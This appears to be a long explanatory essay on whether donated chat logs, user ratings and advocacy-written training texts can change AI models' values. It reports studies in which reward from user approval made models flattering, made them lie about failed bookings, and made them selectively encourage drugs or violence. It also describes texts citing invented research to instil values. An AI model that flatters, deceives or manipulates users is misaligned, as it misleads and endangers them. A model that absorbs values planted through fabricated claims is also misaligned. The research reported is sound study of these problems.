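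Even the smallest correlation in the table can make a large sample misleading. Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 for Donald Trump's supporters in a large 2016 election survey, meaning that they were slightly less likely to take part and say they supported him. At that level, responses from 1% of eligible American voters, about 2.3 million people, would be only as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

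Recruiting more donors does little to correct for differences between donors and other users. If the 10,000 donors became 20,000 and supporters were still three times as likely to join, support among donors would still be 75%. Even if half of all users donated, a correlation of 0.05 between donating and support would make their data only as accurate for estimating support as a random sample of 400 users. To calculate that correlation, a developer needs some information about users who didn't donate, which the donations don't contain.

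### The vaccination surveys of 2021

Researchers can rarely check survey answers against the truth, but in 2021 they could do so for COVID-19 vaccination. Three surveys asked American adults whether they had received a vaccine, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted the doses actually given. Bradley and colleagues, including Meng, compared the surveys with that count.

| Survey | Typical number of respondents | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
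|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 percentage points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 per round | 14 percentage points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 per round | 4.2 percentage points |

In April, the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly responses were only as informative as fewer than 10 random ones. Its organisers had invited a random selection of active Facebook users, and the Census Bureau had invited a random selection of households for which it had a phone number or email address. Bias still came from who could be reached and who chose to answer. The organisers of a donation programme that anyone can join have even less control over who takes part.

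Statistical correction didn't eliminate the errors in the large surveys. The Facebook survey adjusted for age and gender but not for education, and people without a degree were underrepresented by nearly 20 percentage points. The Census survey did adjust for education and race, but its estimate was still more than 10 points too high in late May. People who answered apparently differed from people of the same age, education and race who didn't answer.

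Axios-Ipsos did better mainly because it recruited people by post and gave tablets and internet access to those who had none. When Bradley and colleagues adjusted one of its rounds for only age and gender, as the Facebook survey did, the result was 2 points too high, compared with 11 points for Facebook's at the time.

Later studies found similar problems elsewhere. In India, *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found that an online survey with about 25,000 respondents at a time was wrong by 37 points on average, while one with about 2,700 was still wrong by 14. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* found that 29 of 34 surveys differed significantly from the true vaccination rate, and 24 of those overestimated it.

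### When self-selection does no harm

Selection matters much less when a developer isn't trying to learn what users in general think. Meng stresses that the same data can be excellent for one purpose and useless for another. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation out of 100,000. A random sample of 1,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of including a case, but a single donor who noticed the mistake can prove that it happens. People who run into problems are also more likely to donate, which helps here. Similarly, a developer can use the Character.AI logs to test how a model responds to someone who mentions suicide, whether or not the donors were typical, but can't use them to estimate how common such conversations are.

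Donation is also a good way to find rare expertise. If one adult in 10,000 repairs church organs, a random sample of 1,000 adults will probably include nobody who does. A developer who wants better advice on organ repair would do better to ask for volunteers. It doesn't matter that organ repairers are overrepresented among the volunteers, because the developer needs accurate corrections, which other specialists can check.

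This reasoning applies to facts but not to values. A hospice nurse can correct a model's mistake about a painkiller, but nurses who donate data may not share other nurses' or patients' views on how the model should discuss assisted dying. Reports of failures can also be lopsided, because users have a reason to report unnecessary refusals but not dangerous help that they wanted. A developer who fixed only the problems donors reported could end up with a model that refuses too little.

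## Do donated conversations and ratings make models better aligned?

A direct test would train two copies of a model identically, except for adding donated data to one, and then compare their values using tests chosen in advance. Nobody appears to have published such a test. Bhatia's team came close by measuring a model's stances as they fine-tuned it on WildChat, but the change they saw most likely came from GPT-3.5's replies, not from the users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta, 2025) compared three versions of a model that differed only in how much weight training gave to users' heart reactions. It measured helpfulness and safety but not values, and the hearts came from ordinary users who probably weren't thinking about shaping a model.

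Even in a direct test, someone would have to decide what counts as better aligned. If donations made a model more religious, researchers could measure the change, but religious and secular users would disagree about whether it was an improvement. Most researchers avoid this problem by measuring how well a model follows instructions, but they learn little about its values that way.

### Different raters prefer different models

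Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* and paid them £9 an hour. Participants first described their values and how they wanted a chatbot to behave. The researchers then asked each participant to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant scored every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". This produced 8,011 conversations with 21 models.

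The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, one small Mistral model placed seven places higher among participants born in Africa, and Google's PaLM 2 placed four places lower among those born in the US. Some of these shifts may be due to chance, because random groups of 100 participants also disagreed about the order of the top ten models. The ranking also depended on the subject. Claude 2 did better in open conversations than in controversial ones, while an open model called Zephyr did the opposite.

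Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting one group choose a model for everyone. They drew a group from their US sample, picked the model that the group rated highest, and checked how much other people liked it. Small groups tended to choose less popular models than large groups did. Groups of 100 men tended to choose models that the whole US sample liked less than those chosen by groups of 100 representative people. Groups of 100 white participants chose models that did well with the whole sample but worse with non-white participants, so a developer who looked only at the average would miss the harm.

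No choice of raters would have satisfied everyone. When US participants saw the most popular model alongside three others, they chose it at most 45% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random choice.

PRISM also suggests that volunteers and recruited participants can favour different models. OpenAI's GPT models ranked significantly lower in PRISM than on Chatbot Arena, where anyone can vote, and some open models ranked higher. This may be because the participants differed or because they asked different questions. Chatbot Arena's visitors ask more about coding, while PRISM's participants were steered towards controversial topics.

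The preferences people stated in the survey were only weakly related to how they rated responses in conversation. A donor's written principles and ratings could therefore push a model in different directions. Kirk's team found that changing the raters may change which model a developer chooses, but they didn't train a model on the ratings, so their experiments don't show whether adding volunteers' ratings to training would improve a model.

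### Raters can only choose from the answers they see

Even a perfectly representative group of raters can't teach a model a preference that none of the available answers expresses. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model offers four secular answers, a religious rater has to pick one of them.

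To find out how often this happens, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw four possible answers to each of 20 everyday requests. The team had written or selected three of the answers to differ in values, and the fourth was a Llama model's default answer. The main comparisons used two scales from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression.

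People in every country varied widely on both scales, but almost all of the 21 models' answers in English were secular and favoured self-expression. These answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model produced four answers to the same request in the usual way, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time on average.

Zhang and colleagues then asked a model to write four answers "that represent diverse values". This raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%. In the other 40%, people with traditional values had no matching answer to choose, so their votes could only express other preferences, such as for a shorter answer or a friendlier tone.

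To test how this affects training, the team paired PRISM's opening messages with either ordinary answers or deliberately varied ones. GPT-4o simulated a rater who always chose the answer closer to one set of values, such as traditional values, and the team trained Llama models on those choices. With ordinary answers, including PRISM's original ones from 21 models, the trained models' answers were closer to the chosen values than the same models' answers before this training only about half the time, no better than chance. With varied answers, they were closer about 70–90% of the time.

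This is the best evidence that ratings can change a model's values, but it doesn't show what donors' ratings would do. GPT-4o made every choice according to one value and also scored the results. Real raters have mixed motives and disagree with one another.

Meta used the varied answers to build a public dataset, Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For 44% of them, the annotator also explained the choice, which gives a developer some idea of whether it was about values or style. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 shared prompts, so researchers can see where annotators disagree.

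Donation tools rarely offer varied answers. Someone who clicks a thumbs-down in ChatGPT can reject a secular answer but can't choose a religious one that the model never wrote. Developers could show donors more varied answers, or let them write the missing answer, as OpenAssistant's volunteers did.

### Learning from what users write next

A donated conversation often includes a user's complaint about the model's answer or a correction to it. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had GPT-4o sort the user messages in WildChat. About 27% asked the model to try again and gave some feedback, while about 1% praised it.

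Several teams have trained models on these messages. The simplest approach is to have a model rewrite the disappointing answer to address the complaint, then train it to prefer the new version. *WildFeedback* (2024) used a similar approach to build a dataset of preferences from real ChatGPT conversations. Training on the version made with GPT-4 raised the score of Microsoft's small Phi 3 model from 24.3% to 34.9% on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers with those of a reference model.

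In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) found a way to train models without the rewriting. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, the model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they wanted only one word. The researchers show the model the complaint and recalculate the probability of each word in its original answer. The complaint makes the extra words less likely, so training teaches the model to write them less often, even when no one has complained.

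The team applied this method to 14,000 WildChat conversations and tested four models before and after. On AlpacaEval 2, Qwen3-8B rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and the smaller Qwen3-4B from 37.9% to 46.1%. Both also became slightly better at following precise instructions, but Qwen3-4B lost 1.2 points on hard maths and coding questions.

These gains are real but mostly modest, and it isn't obvious that the users' comments always cause them. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, checked this by having GPT-4o-mini write new answers to prompts that had drawn complaints, sometimes with the complaint in view and sometimes without. They then trained the weaker Vicuna-7b on each set of answers. With WildChat data, its scores were:

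| Training data for Vicuna-7b | MT-Bench (short questions) | WildBench (harder questions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| New answers written without the complaint | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| New answers written with the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Training on the complaints improved the model's answers to short questions, but on harder ones the model did worse than with no extra training. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

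Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) reply to this work in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, arguing that the tests are at fault. They gave models 1,000 flawed answers from real conversations to revise. A large model fixed 89% of the problems with the user's feedback and 70% without it. A small model fixed 53% with feedback and 26% without. But when only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, an automated judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. If automated judges miss real corrections this often, benchmarks that rely on them may underrate what users contribute.

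The 89% is uncertain because another language model judged which problems had been fixed, and its judgments agreed only weakly with a human checker's on real conversations. They agreed well on a second set of answers, into which the team had inserted errors. On that set, feedback raised the large model's success rate from 86% to 96% and the small model's from 43% to 78%. But a model with access to the errors wrote that feedback, so it was probably more precise than most users' complaints.

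Developers also have to work out which complaints apply to everyone. One user in the data asked for a pasta recipe and only later mentioned that it should be vegan. A model trained naively on this exchange might start giving vegan recipes to people who hadn't asked for them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model filter out such cases, and it kept about 48% of the complaints. Sorting complaints about values is much harder, because a complaint that an answer is too secular may be a personal taste or a fair criticism of the model. Jin and colleagues avoid some of this problem by summarising each user's habits and training the model to adapt to them, but they also had to filter out low-quality data.

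### When approval becomes the goal

Users' praise is a riskier signal than their complaints. Liu's team found that prompts were slightly more toxic than average when users praised the answers, because some users praise a model for fulfilling a request it should have refused.

Han and colleagues ran the clearest experiment on training for approval. Users of Meta's chatbot can put a heart on an answer, and they do so for about one in 1,000. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts, then used it alongside reward models for helpfulness and safety to train three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

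| Weight on hearts in training | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The models that received more hearts were less helpful and scored lower on safety, although the paper's introduction describes helpfulness and safety as maintained. They were also more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so the model trained with the most weight on hearts learned to say goodbye. It said goodbye repeatedly to one user who was typing gibberish.

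A few weeks before Han's paper came out, OpenAI had a similar problem with a model used by hundreds of millions of people. On 25 April 2025 it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

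A small change in the weight on approval can have this effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.2 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.8. If approval is added with a weight of 0.3, the honest answer wins by 1.06 to 0.94. If the weight rises to 0.6, the flattering answer wins by 1.18 to 1.12, even though people rate both answers the same as before.

OpenAI's usual checks didn't stop the update. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery and launched the update anyway. It began to withdraw the update three days after completing the rollout. Afterwards it promised to add tests for flattery and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy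 in GPT‑4o*, the company also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

The episode is weaker evidence than Han's experiment because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how ChatGPT used its memory of past chats. The company calls its explanation an early assessment. Still, the two cases support the same conclusion. The people who clicked thumbs-up were just rating individual answers they liked, not trying to make the chatbot flattering.

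Simulations had already shown that the results could be much worse. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained a small Llama 3 model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Some asked for help with a booking that failed because of a technical error. They disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to tell them the booking had gone through. Others wanted encouragement to take drugs or commit violence, and the model learned to provide it.

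In one version, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and encouraged only them, giving the others sensible advice. A developer checking a random sample of conversations could easily have missed this, and standard tests for flattery and toxicity often did. Mixing in safety training or using another model to filter out bad conversations helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler manipulation.

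Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment couldn't show how common such users are. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of the same problem in real Claude conversations. Their software flagged conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users left moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI. Severe cases of the most common type, false beliefs, made up fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations sampled.

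Among rated conversations, those flagged as moderate or severe received a thumbs-up more often than average, so real users sometimes reward the kind of behaviour that Williams's simulated users rewarded. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes gave a higher score to the more harmful option. Sharma and colleagues didn't train a model on the users' ratings, and they acknowledge that some people may want to defer to an AI.

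Almost none of this evidence concerns people who rate answers as a deliberate donation. Someone thinking about future users may be less easily flattered than someone enjoying a chat, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### What a satisfaction score leaves out

An honest rating can also omit the most important information. In a two-week trial of *MonitrLLM*, a browser extension, 26 American students submitted 206 of their ChatGPT conversations. They rated their satisfaction with each one from 1 to 5 and could add what they had been trying to do and how it went. The researchers analysed the 194 conversations they could still retrieve.

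The average score was 4.19, and the students gave 80% of conversations a 4 or a 5. Yet 45 of the 194 conversations (23%) had failed. The researchers counted a conversation as failed only when the student's note or score showed that they hadn't got what they wanted. Failed conversations still averaged 3.02, in the middle of the scale, and those with factual errors averaged 3.57.

One student exchanged more than 16 messages with ChatGPT, called it helpful and gave it a 4, but noted that it had been wrong about 10% of the time, including in its citations. A developer who saw only the score would have treated this conversation as a success and might have trained a model to imitate it. Conversations with follow-up messages failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% for those with a single question, so a developer could also have been misled by taking the conversation's length as a sign of enthusiasm.

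The students' notes help developers identify what went wrong. The most common failure was that ChatGPT had misunderstood the request, which a developer would fix differently from an invented source. But in 11 of the 45 failures, the researchers couldn't tell from the note or the conversation why the student was unhappy. Students also couldn't report errors they hadn't noticed. Because they chose which conversations to submit, the 23.1% isn't an estimate of how often ChatGPT fails students in general.

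### Which donations have evidence behind them

The case is strongest for donated conversations about situations that training data neglects, though much of the evidence is indirect. Kutasov's team showed that a small set of ethical dilemmas can improve a model's conduct in quite different settings, but Claude, not users, wrote those dilemmas. Real users can also supply variety. Jin's team measured how much requests differ from one another in WildChat and in two widely used preference datasets, and WildChat scored 0.865, compared with 0.848 and 0.751 for the others. Developers can also ask for conversations on topics their data lacks. When PRISM's researchers invited people to raise something controversial, they got many more conversations about abortion, gender and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict than when they let people talk about anything.

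There is also good evidence that reports saying what went wrong can make models more helpful. The donor doesn't need to be typical, because a developer can check whether the problem is real. A useful report would include the conversation, what the person wanted and why the answer fell short. Researchers haven't yet tested whether such reports improve a model's values. A developer would still have to decide whether a moral complaint describes a failure or a disagreement.

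Although preference ratings have the strongest evidence of influence on models, they have the weakest evidence of benefit. Zhang's experiments suggest that consistent raters can change a model substantially if the answers they rate differ in values, and PRISM shows that different groups would change it in different ways. Whether the model becomes better aligned depends on who rates, and volunteers are at a disadvantage compared with a carefully recruited sample. A thumbs-up alone is worse still, because a developer can't tell whether the person was informed, helped or flattered.

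Simply training a model to imitate whole transcripts does little good. Even in studies that used transcripts more cleverly, much of the improvement often came from a stronger model. Vicuna scored 28.7 on the harder questions after Liu's team trained it on GPT-4o-mini's answers to randomly chosen WildChat prompts, slightly more than the 28.0 it got from prompts that had drawn complaints. The user's side of a transcript is usually the valuable part, and donors can make it more valuable by adding a sentence about what they wanted.

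## Can advocates change a model's values by writing texts for it?

People who want to influence a model can also write something, publish it where developers' software will copy it, and hope that future models learn from it.

In *You Should Write More Online*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that people who stop publishing online are erasing their values and preferences from future language models. He thinks much of the value of writing today lies in getting text into training data, and says he would pay to have his own website included. He also suspects that early text could matter most. Developers train new models partly on text that older models wrote, so an idea that enters the training data now could pass from one generation to the next. He reports that some models already take on a mentor persona called "Gwern", and another observer traces this to his early writing about language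 models.

The economist Tyler Cowen gives more practical reasons in his January 2025 column *Consider your words carefully, AI is listening*. He advises people who dislike a model's view of a topic to publish something about that topic that is free to read. As more people ask chatbots questions, anyone who persuades a model even slightly also reaches its users. Cowen adds that models may favour writers who treat them as important, though he calls this conjecture. He also says that writing for models is probably a writer's best chance of intellectual immortality.

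The blogger Scott Alexander doubts that advocates can change a model's values this way. In Astral Codex Ten's *Writing For The AIs*, he imagines writing a good argument for atheism. He expects companies to settle what a model says about religion in post-training, because the subject is too sensitive to leave to the training text. If they didn't, his essay would be "a drop in the ocean" of everything people have written about God. And a superintelligent AI that thought the question through for itself would go far beyond anything the essay could add.

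### One essay among billions of pages

Alexander is right about a single essay on a much-discussed subject. The documents about well-behaved AI that cut misaligned choices from 45% to 9% in Tice's experiment totaled 5.5 billion tokens. To match that, advocates would need about 2.75 million essays of 1,500 words (roughly 2,000 tokens) each. The documents were also closely matched to the test. For each of the 2,671 questions in the main test set, language models had written an average of about 2,800 documents about AIs in similar situations.

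A small group with some money for computing can produce far more text than a single writer. In 2025 Alexander's grant programme gave Aaron Silverbook $5,000 towards generating about 5,000 novels in which AI turns out well. Alexander had proposed something similar at the end of a sceptical blog post, though he says in the announcement, quoted in *Here's an Idea for You* (2025), that he thought he was joking. The finished novels, which Silverbook describes in *Silicon Morality Plays*, retell out-of-copyright plots, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, with a helpful AI companion. In a progress report, *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, he says the grant covered a small part of the cost of generating about a billion tokens.

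Tice and colleagues needed fewer than a billion tokens when they added their documents late in training. They gave one model the documents throughout its training and gave another about a tenth as many, only in the last 1% of training. After the same post-training, the first model chose misaligned options 13.2% of the time and the second 15.2%. Advocates can therefore generate enough text, but only a developer can place it at the end of training.

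An essay is also more likely to stand out if few people have written about its subject. For example, little has been written about how AI systems should treat fish, whereas the literature on atheism is vast.

Some critics have the opposite worry, that stories about dangerous AI will make models dangerous. The worry has some basis, since removing most text about AI made Tice's models choose misaligned options less often. But when the team added billions of tokens about badly behaved AI, the rate of misaligned choices rose only from 45% to 51%, and it didn't rise at all on dilemmas those documents hadn't covered. After post-training, the model trained on the added text was less misaligned than the ordinary one.

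Good fiction may also not be the best kind of text for advocates to write. Silverbook's team next generated 40,000 short stories about angelic beings who always help humanity. Geodesic Research, the group behind the Tice experiments, trained a model on them and told it that it was one of these beings. According to *Special persona training hyperstition progress report 2*, the results were mildly positive, but blunt, repetitive statements that the beings are always good seemed to work better. Silverbook became more pessimistic about fiction and concluded that his stories were not repetitive enough for training, even though they were already "far too repetitive for human enjoyment".

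### How animal advocates prepare training data

Animal advocates have gone further than most in turning this idea into a programme. Open Paws, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for the animal movement, planned to ask more than 1,000 volunteers to judge how biased existing models are against animals. It would turn their feedback into public datasets and tests, and campaign for AI companies to adopt them. Soon after launch, it had more than 75 volunteers. It budgeted $45,000 for data collection and $25,000 to $150,000 for the campaign, and rated as medium the risk that it would fail to influence the companies.

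Contributors to Hyperstition for Good, a 2026 project, give only an idea, whereas the volunteers in that plan give judgements. ("Hyperstition" is the notion that a story can help bring about what it describes.) Two organisations run the project: Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, a small research group, and Sentient Futures, which trains people to work on AI and animals. A visitor to the project's website types a prompt about animal welfare or the possible sentience of digital minds, and a language model writes an essay or story in which AI systems protect non-human beings. The setting, species and style vary at random.

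The project scores each text by running it through Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta. The model represents the text internally as long lists of numbers, and a tool called a probe measures how strongly those numbers point in a direction associated with compassion. The project offers $5,000 in prizes for high-scoring texts. It plans to assemble the best ones into a collection for midtraining and offer it to AI developers.

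The project is easy to join, but it gives contributors little say over the values in the texts. They choose the subject, while the organisers have already decided that the AI in the story will defend animals, so even a thousand different prompts could produce texts that all express the organisers' view. The prizes are also a problem, because a high score shows that a text resembles what one small model associates with compassion, not that it would make a model behave better.

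### What 3,000 documents did

The best evidence for the animal-welfare approach comes from Compassion Aligned Machine Learning itself. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on roughly 3,000 documents in the style of institutional reports. The documents presented concern for animals as something competent institutions already practise and benefit from, rather than telling the model to care about animals. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, wrote them from a template filled in with institutions, subjects and styles chosen at random from lists.

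One version of the template began with the statement that "recent Berkeley research" had found that helpful, harmless and honest AI systems naturally develop empathy for non-human entities. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that appeals to trusted institutions were especially effective. They also found that the model became more compassionate when the documents tied concern for animals to being an AI assistant than when they promoted animal welfare in general.

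The researchers built a test called ANIMA to measure the results. It has 26 questions on subjects such as farming, wildlife and research, and a language model marks each answer as a pass or fail on up to 13 criteria. One criterion is whether the answer mentions large-scale harm to animals even when the user hasn't raised it. The researchers compared a model trained on the documents with one trained on questions and compassionate answers about animals. They then trained both models further on ordinary examples unrelated to animals.

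| Further training on unrelated examples | ANIMA score after documents | ANIMA score after questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 examples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 examples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The remaining half-point difference is not statistically significant. The gap closed because the model trained on documents lost much of its score and the other model improved. Ordinary training in answering questions also raised an untreated model's score from 10.2% to between 17% and 20%, so ANIMA partly measures how well a model answers questions in general.

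The comparison before further training isn't a fair test of documents against questions and answers. As Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge, the model trained on documents learned from about 27 times as many tokens about compassion (5.12 million, against 0.19 million for the model trained on questions and answers). A better comparison is with a model they trained on similar documents about urban density. It scored 44.8%, while one trained on the animal documents scored 55.7%. The animal documents also made the model more compassionate towards people, though they never mentioned humans.

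The results also call for caution because the researchers support the cause they are testing, and their organisation helped write the test. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both generated the documents and graded the answers. Documents from Gemini led to a score of 46.7%, compared with 38.4% for documents from Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.3% for those from Grok 4 Fast. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that Gemini writes better training data, but it may instead give higher grades to answers that sound like its own. They haven't yet checked its grades against those of human experts.

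### Whether the effect survives later training

In *Helpfulness Hurts*, the same group (Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) then studied which kinds of later training do the most damage. They started with a Llama model already trained on 3,000 rows of compassion data, trained copies of it further on either general helpfulness data or coding data, and tested them on 30 English questions from a newer version of ANIMA.

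| Later training | ANIMA score |
|---|---|
| None | 60.2% |
| Fine-tuning on helpfulness examples | 35.7% |
| Fine-tuning on coding examples | 65.2% |
| Reinforcement learning on helpfulness prompts | 15.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on coding prompts | 30.3% |

The small rise after fine-tuning on code isn't statistically significant, so coding examples preserved the compassion but didn't clearly add to it. Seawell and colleagues think helpfulness training interferes more because it overlaps with moral advice. They also argue that a model trained to please users will stop raising concerns that users didn't ask about.

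A simpler explanation is that the helpfulness examples, which came from a dataset with known quality problems, made the model worse in general. ANIMA includes control questions that check whether a model can distinguish sentient beings from things that plainly aren't sentient. The model's score on these fell from 56% to 22%, and it also did worse on a broader test of moral reasoning. The paper recommends coding data as a way to preserve values, but reinforcement learning on coding prompts still halved the ANIMA score. This conflicts with the group's earlier paper, in which Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that reinforcement learning did little harm to compassion.

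The values in Tice's models lasted through post-training on more than two million conversations, while 5,000 examples were enough to erase the animal documents' advantage. Tice's team used about a thousand times as much text and trained its models from scratch. Brazilek and Tidmarsh added their documents to a model that had already been trained as an assistant, and they suggest that this difference in order may explain why their effect was less durable. Tice's test also used a question format that the models had been trained on.

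Baines and colleagues' trading-ship experiment showed that a few contrary examples can undo midtraining. They also found that even neutral later training can weaken it. After fine-tuning on cases where the egalitarian charter and profit led to the same choice, a model midtrained on texts about the charter still followed it noticeably more often than a model that wasn't. After reinforcement learning on the same kind of cases, without step-by-step reasoning, the difference was very small. When the researchers let the model reason before answering, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the profitable option.

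Baines's team also cites March 2026 research from OpenAI, which found that the effects of alignment midtraining tend to disappear when a model learns to reason. According to their summary, OpenAI saw no clear improvement on more realistic tests of chat and tool use. Alexander's view that post-training decides the outcome therefore looks largely right when the developer does nothing to reinforce what the model learned from the documents.

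### When a developer writes the texts itself

Anthropic's experiments show what happens when a developer does reinforce them. Kutasov and colleagues suspected that Claude had learned from science fiction to expect AI characters to behave badly. Models behaved worse in a fictional test when the researchers gave the AI a name other than Claude. The team therefore had a language model write stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution. In many of these stories, a character set boundaries, handled self-criticism or stayed calm in a difficult conversation, and the narration explained the reasons for its choices.

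Adding about 12,000 of the stories, some 30 million tokens, to documents about the constitution reduced misbehaviour on tests of blackmail and sabotage by a factor of between 1.3 and 3, even though the stories weren't about either. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, probably in part because that training also rewarded harmless behaviour. Anthropic says it has used the paper's methods on every model it has released since Claude Opus 4.5.

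Anthropic's advantages over outside advocates are mostly practical. It decides when the model sees the texts and what training follows, and it can rewrite documents that don't work. An advocacy group that publishes a collection can't do any of this. Even if a developer used the collection, the group might never find out, and later training for helpfulness could remove most of the collection's effect.

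No AI company appears to have said publicly that it trained a released model on advocates' texts. The closest is Silverbook's remark in *Silicon Morality Plays* that "some lab folks" were experimenting with his novels to see whether they could quickly disprove the idea behind them. Tice's team used stories from Silverbook's project in some midtraining experiments, but only on research models. Hyperstition for Good describes its data as open for use in training, but this only means that developers are free to use it.

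Anima International, an animal-protection group, writes in *Aligning AI to Animal Welfare* that AI companies no longer train on everything they can copy from the web. Companies now choose documents they expect to improve their models, so advocates need a dataset that a company's researchers would want. The group lists what such data would look like as an open question. It suggests well-sourced Wikipedia articles as one option, because companies value them for training and editors quickly remove unsupported additions.

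### Would a more capable model think past the text?

Alexander's doubt about superintelligence is the hardest to test because researchers can't experiment on a superintelligence. Tice's models have 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), Brazilek and Tidmarsh's have 8 billion, and Baines's team used models with up to 110 billion. Kutasov and colleagues applied their methods to leading models of the time, but warn that the methods may become less effective as models grow more capable.

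One of their results suggests that giving reasons may help. Training Claude on examples in which it simply avoided an unethical shortcut reduced its misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included Claude explaining its values, the rate fell to about 3%. A good essay also gives reasons, which a capable model could apply to cases the author never considered.

But a capable model could also find the flaws in those reasons. A model that learned from invented Berkeley research to respect animals might lose some of that respect when it checked the literature. An essay based on real evidence about pain in fish would hold up, but a model capable of checking that evidence could probably have found it without the essay. Adam Scholl, an alignment researcher who spoke to The American Scholar for *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening*, thinks writers may keep some influence as models improve,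 but an "uninspiring amount".

### Filling a gap or imposing an ethic?

Advocates say they are adding a perspective that is missing from training. Animals can't write essays or rate answers, and Seawell and colleagues argue that the guidelines companies give their raters leave out animal welfare. On this view, a model trained on existing writing already has values about animals, learned from texts that mostly treat them as products, and adding the missing perspective would correct those values. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also report no measurable loss in ability or in resistance to harmful requests.

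Critics can reply that a small group is trying to write its own ethics into a product that everyone uses. ANIMA's scoring partly supports this objection. Seawell and colleagues say their coding-trained model doesn't behave like an activist. Only 24 of its 603 answers on the broader moral test used terms such as "speciesism" or "plant-based", and it gave recipes for meat sandwiches without moral comment. But they report that the sandwich answer scored 0% on ANIMA. To score higher on that question, a model would presumably have to bring up the animals, and many people who had only asked for a recipe would call that preaching.

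Advocates also criticize models for some behavior that other people value. Faunalytics' *CompassionBench*, which explains the test to animal advocates, expresses concern that many models put cultural and religious sensitivity ahead of discussing animal welfare. Developers disagree about how far a model should go in raising animal welfare. In June 2026, Anima International noted that Anthropic's constitution told Claude to consider the welfare of animals, while OpenAI's equivalent used a reply advocating animal welfare as an example of an "overly moralistic tone". Anima International also says that even animal advocates disagree on basic questions about how the world should change.

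Alexander feels uneasy about his own influence for a similar reason. He distinguishes the basic rules of a free society, such as fairness and freedom, from the personal ideals people build on them. An AI would probably need the basic rules before it cared what he thought, and he doesn't think he should impose his ideals on other people. Concern for animals is hard to place in this scheme because most people oppose cruelty, but far fewer think eating meat is wrong.

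The gap-filling argument is convincing for information. If models lack information about how fish experience pain, advocates can supply studies that anyone can check and that readers with other values can also use. The argument is much weaker for texts designed to change a model's values. Compassion Aligned Machine Learning tested different writing styles on two small models and found that moral language made their answers more pro-animal, while hedging made them less so. It now advises advocates to assert a position. Although that may be good advice for persuading a model, it would be a bad way to inform one because much of the evidence about animal minds is uncertain.

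The invented research is worse, because training on those documents would teach the model false claims about what scientists have found, regardless of what the developer thought of the cause. The developer could avoid this by accepting only accurate, sourced texts, but would need a way to screen them.

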